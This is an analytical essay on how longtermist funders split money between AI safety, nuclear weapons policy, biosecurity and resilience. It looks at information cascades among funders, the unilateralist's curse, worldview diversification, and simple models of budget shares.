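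Open Philanthropy could have replaced the donor. It had already recommended a small grant for Robichaud's programme in April 2022, worth $500,000 over two years according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. But Todd writes that Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants and concentrated on AI and biosecurity. He didn't think this was obviously a mistake. He wasn't sure that nuclear policy was a better use of money than AI safety, and he thought the main argument against funding nuclear policy was that governments are hard to influence.

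Open Philanthropy's doubts about nuclear risk as a cause went back to a brief investigation around 2015, now published as Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Its staff found that major American foundations were spending about $30 million a year on the subject, and governments much more. American and Russian arsenals had been shrinking since the end of the Cold War, so progress might continue without more philanthropy. The people they consulted saw few ways for a donor to speed up that progress, though they did see gaps in policy work outside the United States and in advocacy.

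Some of that reasoning was out of date by 2022. Toma lists Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats, the growth of China's and North Korea's arsenals, and the lack of limits on Iran's programme. She also expected New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, to expire in February 2026 without a successor, and it did. Toma is a nuclear specialist who wanted funders to enter the field, but most of these events can be verified without relying on her judgment.

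If Open Philanthropy had based its funding only on estimates of danger, it should have moved towards nuclear work in these years. But it could have had evidence for staying out, because a conflict can become more dangerous while donors lose what little influence they had over it. The collapse of arms control talks between Russia and the United States fits that description. There is no published reassessment from 2022 or later showing how its staff weighed the danger against donors' influence.

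### Who replaced some of the money

In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation announced the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders with $10.2 million to spend over two years. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) lists the other backers as Longview, Founders Pledge and the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens. The consortium's budget of about $5 million a year is a third of what MacArthur had given, and not all of it was new to the field, since Carnegie had funded nuclear work for years.

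The consortium received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and awarded $5.4 million to 12 projects, on subjects such as nuclear escalation in space and the size of China's arsenal. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists Longview as a funder of ten of them. Nine of the 12 grants were smaller than the $500,000 minimum Axios had expected.

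Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the 12 winners came from a pool of promising proposals worth more than $68 million. The consortium could pay for only about 8% of what it considered promising. "Promising" is a lower standard than "worth funding", and Longview was trying to attract donors. But even if only a quarter of the pool deserved money, the good proposals would have cost three times as much as the consortium awarded.

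A shortage of grantees is therefore a poor explanation for low nuclear funding in 2025. This evidence is also hard to reconcile with EA Funds' view that there were fewer opportunities in this area. However, EA Funds was looking for new projects that needed less than $150,000, while most of the consortium's winners were established institutions.

Open Philanthropy also found a lot of demand when it called for technical AI safety research proposals in 2025, but it could spend far more than it had planned, while the nuclear funders had no comparable reserve.

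### Biosecurity's late growth

Open Philanthropy has been a large funder of biosecurity throughout, but it gave only about $9 million more in 2024 than in 2016, and inflation accounts for most of the difference. AI funding grew about fifteenfold over the same period.

The COVID-19 pandemic happened between those two dates and showed how much pandemics matter, yet funding was only slightly higher at the end of the period than at the beginning. It may have risen and fallen again in between. Open Philanthropy cared most about engineered pathogens far worse than COVID-19, and a natural outbreak isn't direct evidence about those. COVID-19 also led governments to spend heavily on pandemics, so a private donor could reasonably have thought the field less neglected than before.

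Funding then more than doubled in 2025 and again in the first eight months of 2026. One possible reason is that the risk changed. AI models had begun to outperform human experts on some virology tasks, and in December 2024 scientists warned about mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. By March 2026 Coefficient Giving was describing work on mirror bacteria as part of its biosecurity programme.

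Staff leadership is another possible explanation, but the dates fit only partly. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the programme, joined in 2019, so his presence can't explain why the money grew so much later. But he did produce a plan that covers protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that keep pathogens out, systems that detect unfamiliar pathogens, and faster medical countermeasures. The plan may have made larger grants possible, because a funder can spend a lot on respirators and building upgrades without needing many researchers. He may equally have written it because he expected a larger budget.

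The change in leadership above him fits the dates better. Emily Oehlsen began leading grantmaking on both AI and biosecurity around March 2025, and both budgets slightly more than doubled that year. Faster approvals also helped the staff in both areas.

In her post for Coefficient Giving, Oehlsen gave reasons for the expansion, but only the expected arrival of new donors clearly applies to biosecurity. That reason also applies to the funder's other causes, so biosecurity may have grown largely because everything at Coefficient Giving was growing.

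AI-enabled biology could still explain much of the increase in biosecurity funding. If so, evidence about AI raised the budgets for both causes, and comparing them understates the evidence's effect. A breakdown of the biosecurity grants by purpose would help test this, but Coefficient Giving has published only the totals. Its staff have also classified some work on AI's biological capabilities under AI, so the biosecurity totals omit that work.

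### How much AI's growth cost the other causes

The money, the risks, the organisations and the staff changed in different combinations in each area.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biosecurity | Broad resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist money | About $10M a year planned in 2022, but little given until 2025 | Nearly flat from 2016 to 2024, then rapid growth | Fell sharply at SFF after 2023 |
| Risk | Higher by most accounts since 2022 | Probably higher, because of AI and mirror bacteria | Partly follows nuclear and pandemic risk |
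| Organisations able to use money | Many, judging by the 2025 call | Enough to absorb fast growth from 2025, little known before | ALLFED had projects ready, little known about others |
| Responsible staff | Specialists at Longview since 2022 | Same programme head before and during the growth, new senior leader in 2025 | No dedicated grantmaker evident at Open Philanthropy |

The recorded cuts could have freed very little money for AI. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants outside AI came to about $2.2 million a year, the Emerging Challenges Fund gave less than $1 million a year, and ALLFED needed $800,000. Together, these sums of about $4 million a year could have paid for only about 2% of the $183 million rise in Coefficient Giving's AI funding in 2025 alone. The research centres' losses are unknown, but they would have to be enormous to raise that share much. The loss of MacArthur's $15 million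 a year was much larger, but that money was never part of the longtermist total and nobody moved it to AI.

The growth in AI funding therefore came almost entirely from new money. Losing funding to AI may still have badly hurt a small organisation like ALLFED, since a sum that is tiny in an AI budget can pay for half of ALLFED's staff.

The other causes also missed most of the growth in funding before 2025, which doesn't show up in a count of cuts. Nuclear work is the clearest example. Coefficient Giving has had more money for AI than its grantmakers could assess grants for, while Longview began 2026 with four nuclear grantmakers and a fund that could support only a small part of the projects they found. The consortium's entire two-year budget was about the same as Coefficient Giving's initial grant for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's institute.

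## Whether funders copied one another

AI's share of funding was similar at funders that make decisions very differently. This is much better evidence that AI deserves the money if each funder judged for itself than if most of them followed another funder instead of their own information.

Agreement alone doesn't show that anyone copied. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of economic theory about how people learn from each other. It defines a herd as people ending up acting alike, for whatever reason. In an information cascade, people act alike because what they have seen others do outweighs their own information, which no longer affects their choice. People who tell each other everything they know will also end up acting alike, but they will usually be right.

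### How a cascade starts

Suppose several funders consider the same project one after another. The project is equally likely to be good or bad. Each funder investigates and gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 70% of the time. Each funder can see earlier funders' decisions but not their findings. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the funder follows its own signal.

The first funder follows its signal, so its approval shows that the signal was favourable. If the second funder also approves, its signal must have been favourable too, because an unfavourable one would have offset the first and the second funder would have refused.

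Now suppose the third funder's signal is unfavourable. It has two signals for the project and one against. The unfavourable signal cancels one of the favourable ones, which leaves a 70% chance that the project is good, so the third funder approves. It would also have approved with a favourable signal, so the fourth funder learns nothing from its decision. The fourth funder is therefore in the same position as the third and approves whatever its own signal, as does every funder after it.

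If the project is bad, the first two funders will both approve it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Every later funder then approves it too, even if most of them privately found good reasons to refuse. If the first two disagree, their signals cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. Allowing for these restarts, funders eventually settle on approving a bad project about 16% of the time.

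That is better than the 30% error rate of a funder acting alone, so copying helps. But if 11 funders pooled their findings and went with the majority, they would approve a bad project only about 8% of the time, and adding more funders would bring that rate close to zero.

The exact figures depend on what undecided funders do. If they toss a coin, a bad project gets two early approvals about 20% of the time, and the funders eventually all approve it about 25% of the time. After two approvals, a third funder with an unfavourable signal still approves, but the chance that the project is good is now only 57%.

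A cascade also discourages funders from investigating. The third funder will approve the grant regardless of what it finds, so it has little reason to spend months looking.

Copying leads to more mistakes if the first funder has a reputation for good judgment. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the term "fashion leader" for someone whom others believe to have more accurate information. Even if the leader is only slightly more accurate, the second funder copies it, and so does everyone else. The whole field then relies on one investigation and is wrong almost 30% of the time instead of 16%. Judges in the ancient Jewish high court avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority. The equivalent in philanthropy would be for small funders to announce their decisions before Coefficient Giving does.

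### How well longtermist funders fit the model

Longtermist funders fit the model in some ways. The largest of them chose AI early and published a list of its grants. Nobody can observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe, so a mistaken choice could last a long time.

But funders can often see each other's reasons as well as their decisions. SFF's recommenders discuss applicants with each other, and Open Philanthropy published long reports on its reasoning about AI, though not the list of research problems behind Karnofsky's forecast. A funder who read those reports had much more information than a list of approved grants would give.

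Funders also choose how much to give. A funder with doubts might give $200,000 instead of $1 million, and others can learn something from the smaller sum. Cascades don't form if every change in what people know changes what they do at least slightly. But a grant can't be less than zero, so a funder with mild doubts and one with serious objections may both give nothing. Decisions such as whether to start an AI programme are also closer to yes or no.

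In the basic model, a project's value doesn't depend on how many people have already backed it. In philanthropy, the marginal return usually falls as others give, so another funder's support can be a reason to give elsewhere. But Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give about a dollar more. Donors then have a reason to support the same groups as Good Ventures even if they learn nothing from its choices.

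The model's least realistic assumption is that funders gather their information separately. If the first two funders relied on the same adviser, they would both approve a bad project 30% of the time rather than 9%. A third funder who assumed they had judged separately, and whose own signal was unfavourable, would think the project had a 70% chance of being good when the real chance was 50%.

Longtermist funders often shared people or money. For example, Beckstead moved from Open Philanthropy to the FTX Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. Support for AI from several of these funders is therefore weaker evidence than the same support from independent funders would be.

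The clearest case of a funder deferring to other people's choices kept money out of AI. For years, Karnofsky mistook AI researchers' lack of interest in MIRI's arguments for a considered rejection, until a book and a conference changed his mind.

In the example, a hundred approvals can rest on only two favourable signals, so a cascade should be easy to break. If somebody publishes one unfavourable finding, the next funder has a reason to use its own information again.

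AI's large share has not been so fragile. It persisted despite the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk and the sceptical essays that won Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. If funders had mostly been following each other, this criticism should have unsettled some of them. They may have had much more evidence than the two signals in the example, or they may have dismissed criticism too readily. Progress in AI also gave them new reasons to worry during the same period.

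### People who start from the same assumptions

Critics of longtermist funding mostly worry more about everyone thinking alike from the start than about one funder copying another's grants. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, described this problem from her experience of effective altruism between 2015 and 2020. She argued that organisations hired and funded "value-aligned" people because working with people who agree is efficient. The same people then moved between organisations, and some went from receiving grants to making them. Over time, fewer people were left who might notice a mistake.

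Cremer pointed to surveys of the movement's members, 81% of whom favoured consequentialism in 2019, compared with 23% of professional philosophers in a separate survey. Consequentialism is the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. She acknowledged that there was little data on how similarly members think, and that consequentialism might be correct. A shared moral theory could help explain why these funders cared so much about the distant future, but a consequentialist could just as easily have put pandemics ahead of AI.

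In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) warned that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In the published version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that one approach dominates the field and appears to resonate with key funders, including Karnofsky. This approach measures a catastrophe mainly by how much future value it would destroy, and assumes that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value.

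They think this approach favours AI partly because so little is known about it. Researchers have a lot of data about climate change, which limits the scenarios they can propose. Nobody can yet rule out the many speculative ways AI might kill everyone, so AI looks like the more complete threat. This objection was stronger in 2016 than it was after researchers began testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, but these tests still leave a lot of room for speculation about how a catastrophe would happen.

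Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of approaches and more democratic judgment about which risks are worth taking. One reader replied that funders who needed a consensus or a vote could no longer make bold bets or look for neglected causes. The reader also doubted that a citizens' assembly advised by Open Philanthropy's staff would divide the organization's money very differently. If the reader is right, changing who advises the assembly would help more than changing who votes.

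Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought people had accepted the arguments about AI too easily. In EA Global's *How sure are we about this AI stuff* (2018), he noted that AI received only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants and that most members of the movement did not rank it first. Careers organisations, however, already recommended it highly.

80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes Garfinkel's later view that these arguments had received too little scrutiny, given that they had already motivated millions of dollars in spending and many career changes. He also worried that people who had missed the flaws in the old arguments might be no better at judging new ones. But like the funders, he supported expanding the field and believed AI was among the best areas to work on.

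One listener's reaction suggests how loosely some people held their estimates. Just after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, this person thought there was about a 50% chance that, at some point this century, AI would become far more capable in the space of six months. The estimate had fallen to 10–30% before the interview with Garfinkel and fell to 5–20% after it. Another reader defended the old arguments, saying that people had applied them too literally but that the old arguments still supported the newer ones.

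One would expect too little scrutiny in a cascade, because people who will follow the crowd anyway have little reason to check. But there may also have been few people with the time and expertise to do so. Open Philanthropy's detailed reports gave critics something to examine, but only after it had chosen AI.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* explains how people can share a view without copying anyone's grants. It describes a hypothetical student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums and takes a job at an AI company. Careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce the same ideas, and money from the FTX Future Fund helped spread them. Someone like this student could later become a grantmaker and sincerely reach the same conclusions as other grantmakers. The paper concentrates on this community,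 so it gives little idea of whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

### How much insiders disagree

AI safety researchers disagree more than these criticisms might suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight thought the field was too insular, and four thought too many people adopted the views of a few leaders. One suspected that many people defer to others without realising it.

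However, the experts' views varied a lot. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to existing language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted at least part of the usual story of an AI takeover, and two explicitly rejected it. They also disagreed about the field's biggest mistakes.

The interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion, which could have exaggerated the disagreement. All 17 took the existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so they may have agreed that AI deserved the money even if they disagreed about almost everything else.

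Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed too. Its contest judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe varied tenfold, which would be surprising if they were all deferring to one leader. But even the least worried judge could support a very large AI programme, so a funder's staff can debate a lot without much effect on how it divides its money.

### Critics who fear losing money

Cremer wrote that *Democratising Risk* went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and was the most emotionally draining paper she and Kemp had written. Some senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she didn't know if these fears were justified. In reply, one commenter offered to fund detailed criticism of longtermism, or to show proposals to other funders.

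About ten members of the movement raised the same concern in January 2023, in an anonymous critique of more than 20,000 words. They argued that the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, such as a correction to an estimate, but resisted "deep" criticism of its leaders or basic methods. Funders said they wanted to hear from critics, but the group found this hard to trust because grantmakers had such similar backgrounds and opinions.

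When they were later challenged to name work that this fear had suppressed, they replied that there would naturally be few examples, since people who are afraid don't publish. The two examples they gave, Cremer and Kemp's paper and their own critique, had both been published. It is hard to tell how common the problem is without a way to count the criticism that people kept to themselves.

If critics often keep quiet, their silence could mislead even funders who never copy each other. Suppose ten researchers examine a weak argument for spending more on AI. Seven think it is weak and three think it is strong. If six of the seven critics keep quiet, a funder will hear from one critic and three supporters, and could honestly conclude that the argument is strong.

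Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest is some evidence against this worry, because it paid several people to argue that the risk from AI was lower than Open Philanthropy's staff believed. But the winners criticised estimates rather than the funder, so the anonymous authors might call their criticism shallow.

The authors gave the example of an earlier contest for criticism of effective altruism. One pseudonymous entry warned that the movement had a blind spot about money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The entry won no prize, and FTX later collapsed. The judges may have thought other entries were better, but they missed a warning that turned out to be important.

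### The influence of the largest funder

A dominant funder can affect the field before anyone applies for a grant. In 2026 the founder of an advisory firm for major donors argued that Coefficient Giving influences which causes and organisations anyone evaluates, and that smaller organisations usually follow its assessments. He had been in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If a group drops a plan at that stage, no other funder can disagree.

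He would rather have two funders of Coefficient Giving's size than one twice as large. He runs a small fund himself, and he told readers to discount his argument because of his conflict of interest. His fund works in global health, but his firm could benefit if more donors looked beyond the largest grantmakers.

Coefficient Giving accepts part of this argument. In October 2025 it wrote that other funders "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". It cited its own slowness on technical safety as an example and welcomed other organisations that advise donors independently of it.

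Coefficient Giving also offers to build custom portfolios of grants for other donors. If donors accept its recommendations without checking them, they add money to the field without adding new judgment. But if Coefficient Giving explains what it found, including its doubts, they learn more than they could from its list of grants. Sharing reasons is the best protection against a cascade, as long as donors are willing to disagree.

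Close relationships also make the work faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Researchers who think they have only a few years may reasonably value that speed. But the article also warns that when funders and researchers work in the same buildings and socialise together, they may mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so at least one of its grantees felt able to publish this kind of criticism.

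The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this field misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at the time, did not share this enthusiasm. She said in her interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* that testing models from the outside deserved more effort relative to interpretability. In any case, a fashion for one kind of AI research would affect how funders divide money among AI groups more than how much they give to AI overall.

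### When more funders make mistakes more likely

Adding independent funders creates a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If any one of them can fund a project alone, the most optimistic funder decides whether it happens. A harmful project can then be funded because one funder misjudged it, even if all the others refuse.

The table shows how this works when each funder's private signal is right 70% of the time.

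| Who decides | Chance of funding a bad project | Chance of missing a good project |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 30% |
| Three funders, the second and third copy the first | 30% | 30% |
| Three funders, each acts on its own signal | 66% | 3% |
| Three funders share their findings and follow the majority | 22% | 22% |

Three independent funders almost never miss a good project, but they fund a bad one about two thirds of the time. This may be acceptable if the bad project only wastes money, but it is much more worrying if the project could speed up dangerous technology. If the other two funders copy the first, the three do no better or worse than one funder.

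"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", the original paper on the curse, suggests that people who could act alone should share information and give weight to what the others think, rather than give one person all the power. In the example, following the majority produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than having a single funder. The drawback is that good projects with only one supporter no longer get money, and these may include some of the best early grants.

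A single large funder can also make a harmful grant, as Open Philanthropy may have done with its grant to OpenAI. More funders would have prevented that grant only if Open Philanthropy had listened to their objections.

New foundations may also be less independent than they look. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them from Coefficient Giving or recruit people with the same background. The founder of the advisory firm acknowledged this, but pointed out that about 260,000 aid workers had recently lost their jobs, some of whom could become grantmakers. Former aid workers would probably be more useful for global health than for judging AI research.

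New donors could have the same problem. Another 2026 essay argued that Anthropic's employees may give to similar organisations because they share colleagues, advisers and a financial interest in the company. Ten foundations started by former colleagues might make many of the same mistakes, although they would be harder for one person to control.

### How to tell copying from shared evidence

It is hard to tell from grant dates whether funders copied one another, because funders that increase their AI spending after Coefficient Giving does may be following it or reacting to the same progress in AI. Better evidence comes from cases where the largest funder held back for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the work.

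There have been at least two such cases. One is Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024, which ruled out grants to Lightcone Infrastructure. If SFF had been copying Good Ventures, it should have become less willing to fund Lightcone, but it more than doubled its recommendation in 2025. The other is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which started making grants while Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety was flat.

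Both cases are evidence against simple copying, but the funders disagreed about particular AI organisations, not about whether to prioritise AI. Moskovitz had also explained his reasons publicly, so other funders had little cause to think he knew something bad about Lightcone's work.

An experiment would be a better test. Experienced evaluators could each receive the same applications, some for AI and some for other risks, and divide a fixed budget among them. A random half of the evaluators would also learn which applicants Coefficient Giving had already supported. If funders copy one another, that half should give those applicants more money than the other half does. The simplest version of the cascade model predicts a large difference, because evaluators who know nothing about earlier decisions approve a bad project 30% of the time, while those who have seen two approvals always approve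 it.

Some of the evaluators should come from outside effective altruism. If insiders who didn't know what Coefficient Giving had done favoured AI, but equally knowledgeable outsiders did not, the insiders' shared assumptions would be a more likely explanation than copying. If the outsiders also gave most of the money to AI, that would be good evidence that funders had been responding to the same facts.

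SFF could run a cheaper version with its existing process, in which recommenders revise their evaluations after meeting. Publishing their evaluations from before the first meeting would show whether they already favoured AI or came to favour it after meeting. A change could reflect a good argument rather than copying, so SFF would also need to ask recommenders to record why they changed their minds.

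## Whether the money should have been spread more widely

Funders can judge causes honestly and independently and still put too much money into one. Hedging, or spreading money across causes, limits the damage if they are wrong about one of them. Open Philanthropy spread its money through worldview diversification, but this didn't limit how much of its longtermist money could go to AI.

### Dividing money between worldviews

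In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. As an example, he compared GiveWell's top charity, which could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns to free hens from cages, which could do the equivalent of adding a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, but no good if hens don't matter morally.

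A funder that acted only on its best guess about such questions would probably give everything to one cause. In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned instead to divide its capital into buckets and treat each as if it belonged to a person with different values. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* describes the three main ones. A longtermist bucket would fund work such as reducing the risk of global catastrophes. A human-focused bucket would fund work to improve people's lives over a shorter period, such as direct aid and medical research. An animal-inclusive bucket would cover the same period, but with significant weight also given to animals.

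Good Ventures gave several reasons for dividing the money. Giving ten times as much to one cause might achieve only twice as much. Staff who know several causes make it easier to change course later, and a funder with wide experience can influence more donors. Good Ventures also thought that dividing the money was fair to the different worldviews, which it compared to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to split any winnings.

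Karnofsky used the first of these reasons to show that spreading money can do more good even if one worldview looks clearly best. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a dollar spent on the best one does five times as much good as a dollar spent on any other. If each gets a tenth of the money, the best one does five units of good and the other nine do one unit each, for a total of 14. If the best one gets everything, it has ten times as much money but does only twice as much good, for a total of 10. Concentrating the money does more good here only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that his argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

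The staff expected to recommend that at least half of the money go to longtermist work and about 10% to direct aid that clearly helps people in need. The donors would make the final decision.

These proportions have held fairly steady. Berger, posting as albrgr (2024), reported that Open Philanthropy had revised its priorities and expanded its work on global catastrophic risks. That work received about half of the organisation's giving in 2025. In December 2025, the organisation expected a little over 10% of its 2026 giving to go to GiveWell's recommendations (Coefficient Giving, *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025).

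But worldview diversification was no longer the main reason for the GiveWell grant. Coefficient Giving chose the amount mostly because it expected the last dollar to do about as much good at GiveWell as in its own global health work. Berger thought diversification was a modest further reason. Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, thought the comparison of returns already accounted for it. They still disagreed seven months later, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

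### No limit on AI within the longtermist bucket

The 2018 plan set no minimum or maximum for any longtermist cause. Staff would judge each longtermist grant by how much it improved the chances of a good long-term future, and compare that with what the last dollar from the same bucket would otherwise achieve. They mentioned AI, biosecurity, peace between major powers and better government decisions as possible uses of the money. If AI grants had always looked best by this standard, AI could have received the whole bucket.

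Some parts of the plan would have slowed such a change. Open Philanthropy intended to reduce budgets gradually and stay in causes where it had already hired staff and built relationships. It also wanted to spend at least $50 million a year on scientific research, which could include pandemic research. None of this guaranteed money for nuclear risk or food supplies.

A reader later asked whether Open Philanthropy also diversified within its main areas, for example between short and long AI timelines. The reply was that it had no firm divisions beyond the three worldviews, though its staff considered some other differences between grants, such as how soon they would learn whether a grant had worked and how easily they might be fooling themselves.

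Funders had a good reason to treat the longtermist bucket differently. Suppose a funder thinks a hen is equally likely to matter 1% as much as a person or not at all. If the funder measures everything in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5% of a person on average, and cheap help for hens looks excellent. If the funder measures everything in hen lives, a person is worth 100 hens on one view and infinitely many on the other, so helping people always looks better. The answer depends on the unit, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. A funder comparing AI with pandemics mostly avoids this problem, because it can compare how much a dollar spent on each lowers the chance of losing the future.

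However, worldviews also include beliefs about what counts as good evidence. Someone who distrusts long chains of speculation might prefer work on pandemics, which have killed millions, to work on AI takeover, which has never happened. Open Philanthropy could have given that view its own bucket within longtermism. The other reasons for diversifying, such as diminishing returns and the value of expertise, also apply within longtermism.

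The plan did suggest a way to link budgets to evidence. An agreement between the longtermist and near-termist buckets might give longtermist work more money if the estimated risk of civilisation collapsing rose above one level, and less if it fell below another. Open Philanthropy didn't say what those levels might be. A similar agreement for dividing money between AI and the other catastrophic risks, with published levels, would have made it much easier to tell whether evidence was driving AI's share.

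### How much more valuable AI work would have to be

The toy model of a funder dividing money between AI and other risks also works for more than two areas. If spending x dollars in an area does k × ln(x) of good, where k is larger for more valuable areas, each area's share of the budget is its k divided by the sum of all the k's.

If k is 2 for AI and 1 each for biosecurity and nuclear risk, AI gets 2/4 of the money, or 50%. To get 86%, about its share of SFF's 2025 round, AI would need a k of about 12.3, since 12.3/14.3 is 86%. AI work would have to become about six times as valuable relative to the other two areas.

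Logarithmic returns to spending are a reasonable starting assumption. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers a field of unrelated problems, some of which cost ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much to solve as others. If there are about as many problems at each level of difficulty, and the harder ones are no more useful to solve, each tenfold increase in spending brings roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt warns that this approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and that it doesn't suit fields where one discovery matters far more than the rest. AI safety could be an exception on both counts, because it is young and one reliable way to control very capable AI might be worth more than everything else in the field.

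Returns might also fall more slowly than this. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy usually assumes logarithmic returns from grantmaking but has used a flatter curve for GiveWell. Karnofsky's rule of thumb is that ten times as much money does twice as much good. Flatter curves make AI's share much more sensitive to k. The table starts with AI at 50% in each case.

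| Returns curve | Fall in marginal return when spending doubles | Rise in AI's k needed to reach 86% | AI's share if its k only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 50% | 6.1 times | 67% |
| Karnofsky's rule of thumb | 38% | 3.6 times | 73% |
| Square root | 29% | 2.5 times | 80% |
| Open Philanthropy's model of GiveWell | 23% | 2.0 times | 86% |

(If the marginal return is k divided by x to the power η, each area's share is proportional to k to the power 1/η. The four rows use values of η of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.375.)

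The value of k depends on how likely a catastrophe is and on how much of that risk money can remove. Carlsmith doubled his estimate of the risk from AI between 2021 and 2022. With logarithmic returns, this alone would raise AI's share from 50% to 67%. Reaching 86% would also require AI grants to become about three times as effective. With the curve for GiveWell, the doubled risk alone would be enough to reach 86%. But that curve probably falls too slowly for AI safety, because it is easier to buy more bed nets than to find more good researchers.

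Even a precise estimate of the danger from AI wouldn't determine what share of longtermist funding should go to it. We also can't tell from the share alone whether the danger or the supply of good AI organisations has changed.

In 2016, Karnofsky roughly estimated that tens of millions of dollars a year over the following decade could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving's AI funding is now far above that level. The estimate is out of date, because the field can use far more money than it could in 2016, but it is still a reason to ask how much good the last hundred million dollars did.

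### The case for concentrating

Investors usually diversify because losing everything would hurt them much more than doubling their money would help. Karnofsky argued that a philanthropist has less reason to worry about losing everything. A foundation that achieves nothing doesn't go bankrupt, and Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, meaning it cared only about how much good its grants would do on average. A risk-neutral funder will accept a 90% chance of failure if success would do more than ten times as much good as the safe alternative.

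A funder can also concentrate on one cause while total funding remains well spread. Suppose AI and biosecurity are equally valuable, governments already spend $100 million on biosecurity, and nobody else funds AI. A foundation with $100 million should give all of it to AI, so that each area receives $100 million. This argument is strongest when the funder is small and others already support the causes it skips. It gave Open Philanthropy a good reason to put AI ahead of natural pandemics, on which governments spend heavily. It is a weaker reason to neglect nuclear policy now, since the largest private donor has left that field.

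If transformative AI may arrive soon, much of the money for making it safe has to be spent soon too. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and wants to spend half on AI and half on other risks. It thinks AI work will matter only for the next five years, while the other work will matter for 25. It therefore spends $100 million a year on AI and $20 million a year on other risks. AI gets 83% of the foundation's spending for the first five years, even though the two halves are equal in total.

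A high share today could therefore fit an even split in the long run, but only if the foundation saves the rest of the money. If AI takes longer than expected, the AI half will run out after five years, and the foundation will be tempted to spend the other half on AI too. Coefficient Giving also isn't obviously saving money for other causes. It argues that if transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so rich that global health needs much less charity, so it treats short timelines as a reason to spend its global health money sooner as well.

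The strongest reason to concentrate funding on AI is a belief that AI will very probably take control from humanity. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, wants the movement's money spread across more causes. But he accepts in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that his main arguments may seem weak to someone who thinks a takeover is very likely, because almost nothing else would then matter. A funder that shares this belief has little reason to fund other causes as a hedge unless it doubts its own judgment.

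### What a wrong guess would cost

Doubt alone doesn't mean a risk-neutral funder should split its money evenly. In the example with three areas, suppose the funder thinks AI's k is equally likely to be 2 or 12.3. With logarithmic returns, it should use the average, about 7.1, and give AI 78% of the money.

But the funder would lose very little by giving AI somewhat less. The table shows how much it loses by not knowing AI's true k, as a percentage of its budget. A loss of 25%, for example, means that a funder who knew k could have done as much good with a quarter less money.

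| AI's share | Loss if AI's k is 2 | Loss if AI's k is 12.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 25% |
| 70% | 8% | 7% |
| 86% | 31% | none |

Giving AI 70% is never the best choice in this example, but it costs at most 8% of the budget, while each of the more extreme choices could cost a quarter or more. Mistakes cost less when returns are flatter. With square-root returns, the two largest losses are both about 15%.

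This is a good argument for some hedging, as long as the other fields can use the money. Reducing AI's share from 86% to 70% would more than double what the other areas receive, and they might not have enough good projects ready. In nuclear policy, at least, the 2025 call for proposals attracted many more promising projects than its funders could afford.

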